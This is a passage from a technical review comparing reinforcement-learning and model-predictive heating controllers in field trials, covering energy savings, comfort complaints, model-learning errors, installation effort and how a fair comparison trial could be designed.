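The remaining 8% to 11% is a gain in efficiency, probably partly from less use of the backup heater, which needs far more electricity than the heat pump for the same amount of heat. On one cold day, the baseline switched on the backup heater three times, while the other controllers each used it once. On a milder morning, Ibex-RL raised the setpoint in two stages, which kept the load within the heat pump's capacity.

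The two-winter gap also weakens the comparison, because the lines correct for temperature but not for sunshine, wind, or changes in how the occupants used the house between 2023 and 2025.

### Complaints at the requested temperature

The occupants could fill in a survey whenever they felt uncomfortable, and they did so three times during Ibex-RL's month. The first report came on the second day, when the house had become cold. The other two came on 13 and 15 February, when it was −11 °C and 0 °C outside. Both times the room was at 18 °C, the temperature the household had scheduled for that time.

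Those two complaints are hard to attribute to the learning algorithm. The schedule set the temperature at 18 °C from midnight to 6 a.m. and 20 °C otherwise, and a controller that followed it perfectly would have produced the same temperature. The complaints suggest that how the comfort limits are specified matters as much as the control method.

The two controllers also handled comfort differently. The MPC searched for comfort weights that met its 10% PPD ceiling, and its average PPD was 9.9%. Ibex-RL used a fixed comfort weight tuned in simulation. It could not run the same search because the weight affected its plans only through nightly learning. Some of the gap in PPD may therefore come from this design choice. A fairer test would give both controllers the same comfort target.

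The 17 °C floor on setpoints guarded against dangerous cold, but the house was already uncomfortable at Ibex-RL's average of 18.3 °C.

### Learning through a thermostat

Mulayim and colleagues report that Ibex-RL adjusted to the house within one or two days. Its weight on temperature errors rose from about zero to one on the first day, but most of its other values were still changing when the month-long trial ended, so the trial does not show where they would settle.

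The team attributes the cold rooms in severe weather to the comfort price, which favoured saving energy. That may be only part of the explanation, because the weight on the heat pump's power soon fell to zero. The planner then treated that electricity as free, while backup heat remained expensive.

The learned model may also have contributed. Its resistance to outdoor heat loss fell from 1.07 to about 0.9 °C/kW. With the other starting values unchanged, this raises the predicted heat needed to hold 20 °C at −5 °C outside from 17.5 kW to about 22 kW. If a planner designed to avoid backup heat predicts that the heat pump will fall short, it will plan a lower temperature. That temperature becomes the thermostat's setpoint, so the house stays cold even if the heat pump could have kept it warmer.

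The thermostat could have caused the model to overestimate heat loss. It measured the temperature in a different place from the controller's sensor and often stopped the heating before the controller's planned temperature was reached, so the heat pump used less power than planned. If a model is trained as if the planned heat had been delivered, a small rise in temperature looks like rapid heat loss.

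Ibex-RL never explored, so it had little chance of detecting such an error. The data-centre learner that always followed its best plan was limited in the same way, and it produced the most expensive controller of the three. Chen and colleagues found a related problem in a simulated office. When they updated Gnu-RL's model to reduce prediction errors rather than to improve the reward, its predictions became more accurate but the average PPD rose from 9.6% to 18.8%. Ibex-RL also fits its physical values to reduce prediction errors, although it adjusts its cost weights separately.

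The controller still controlled the heating sensibly when the model estimated, impossibly, that sunshine cooled the house, because the thermal circuit still predicted that heating would warm the rooms.

Lost connections harmed the learner more than the MPC. Five failures of outside services or sensors interrupted Ibex-RL for about seven days in total. Suppose the program requests 20 °C, but the message never reaches the thermostat and the house cools to 18 °C. An MPC with a fixed model loses some comfort and then continues as before, but a learner that records the request as carried out wrongly learns that heating barely warms the house, which makes its next plans worse. The team recommends reading the setpoint back from the thermostat before using any measurement for learning.

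### Six days of work or nine

Ibex-RL's main practical advantage was that it saved engineers time. Mulayim and colleagues estimate that installing it in another house would take six engineer-days, compared with nine for the MPC. Setting up the sensors and thermostat connection would take four days in either case, but fitting and tuning would take two days for Ibex-RL and five for the MPC.

These figures are estimates. The first MPC installation took a doctoral student about 190 days, of which 40 were specific to the house. Ibex-RL took about 45 days, but it reused the sensors, software and heat pump data from the earlier project. The two-day figure comes from setting up Ibex-RL in a simulated building and excludes repairs during operation. Each of the five interruptions took between half a day and two days to resolve.

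The team later tried MPC for summer cooling in the same house, with less setup work. They reused the old fitting code without tuning it, which took only two days, but the model was too inaccurate to match the winter's savings. Some of the extra work on the MPC therefore seems to have been necessary.

For most homes, the difference between six and nine days hardly matters. The team estimates that one engineer-day costs more than $1,000, equal to several years of energy savings in a typical house, so neither controller would pay for itself until installation is almost fully automatic.

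### Five months in a test building

*Long-term experimental evaluation and comparison of advanced controls for HVAC systems* (2024) comes closer to a test of model-free against model-based control. The team ran three controllers in a real test building for more than five months. One was a reinforcement learning agent, which Mulayim and colleagues identify as SAC. Another was a hierarchical predictive controller, which planned separately for the rooms and the central system. The third was a policy trained with differentiable predictive control, the method of Drgoňa and colleagues.

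| Controller | Energy saving | Training | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical predictive control | More than 50% | – | Minutes |
| SAC | 48% | Hours | Milliseconds |
| Differentiable predictive control | 30.6% | Minutes | Milliseconds |

SAC saved almost as much as the best predictive controller and clearly more than the other predictive controller. This is the best field evidence that a model-free agent can compete once trained. The small difference between SAC and the best predictive controller does not reliably rank them, given how wide the intervals were in Indiana after 23 days per controller.

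The saving of about 50% calls for some caution, because commercial buildings saved 13% on average in the trials that Khabbazi and colleagues considered reliable. The difference suggests that this building's baseline left unusual room for improvement. All three controllers kept indoor conditions acceptable.

Most control failures came from communication problems rather than from the algorithms. The hierarchical controller also performed worse when its room-level and system-level parts did not share the information they needed, a problem the two trained policies did not have.

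SAC did most of its computing before it took control, whereas the hierarchical controller needed minutes for every decision. That delay is acceptable when setpoints change every 15 minutes but would be too slow for adjusting a valve every few seconds, and the computing load grows if one computer serves many buildings.

### The comparison nobody has run

None of these trials ran a model-free and a model-based learner from scratch, side by side, in one occupied building. The 2026 version of Mulayim and colleagues' paper lists four earlier residential trials of reinforcement learning, but all used model-free agents, and none made that comparison either.

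| Trial | Test days | Agent | Training before the test | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leuven, 2016 | 3 | Fitted Q-iteration | 15 days of live operation | Cooling moved to sunny hours |
| Knoxville, 2020 | 5 | Deep Q-network | Thermal-circuit simulator | 11–21% lower cost |
| Dübendorf, 2022 | 5 | DDPG | Neural-network simulator | 27% less energy |
| Dübendorf, 2025 | 30 | DDPG | Physically consistent neural-network simulator | 26–32% less energy |

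Only the Leuven agent learned from scratch in the building. It used fitted Q-iteration, which repeatedly uses all the stored records to refit its estimate of each action's return, and it chose only between on and off. The later agents' reported energy savings were larger, but each agent started with a simulator that someone had built.

A fair trial in a house would be difficult to design because a house responds more slowly than the university chiller plant, which could switch controllers every day. In the Indiana circuit, a temperature difference left by the previous controller takes about 13 hours to shrink to 5%, so daily switching would spoil more than half of each day's data. Weekly switching would work better, but each learner would miss half the winter's data unless it could also learn from the other's.

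Testing controllers in separate buildings avoids this problem. In *Experimental evaluation of model predictive control and fuzzy logic control*, Langner, Kovačević and colleagues compared heating controllers in three identical buildings. With real households, researchers would also need to swap the controllers between buildings, because one family may open more windows than another.

The trial would also have to be long. In Indiana, the difference between the two controllers, adjusted for indoor temperature, had a margin of error of about ±5.5 percentage points. If that margin shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of days, reducing it to 3 points would take almost 80 usable days per controller, which is most of a heating season. Without the temperature adjustment, even a margin of 5 points would take about 450 days per controller.
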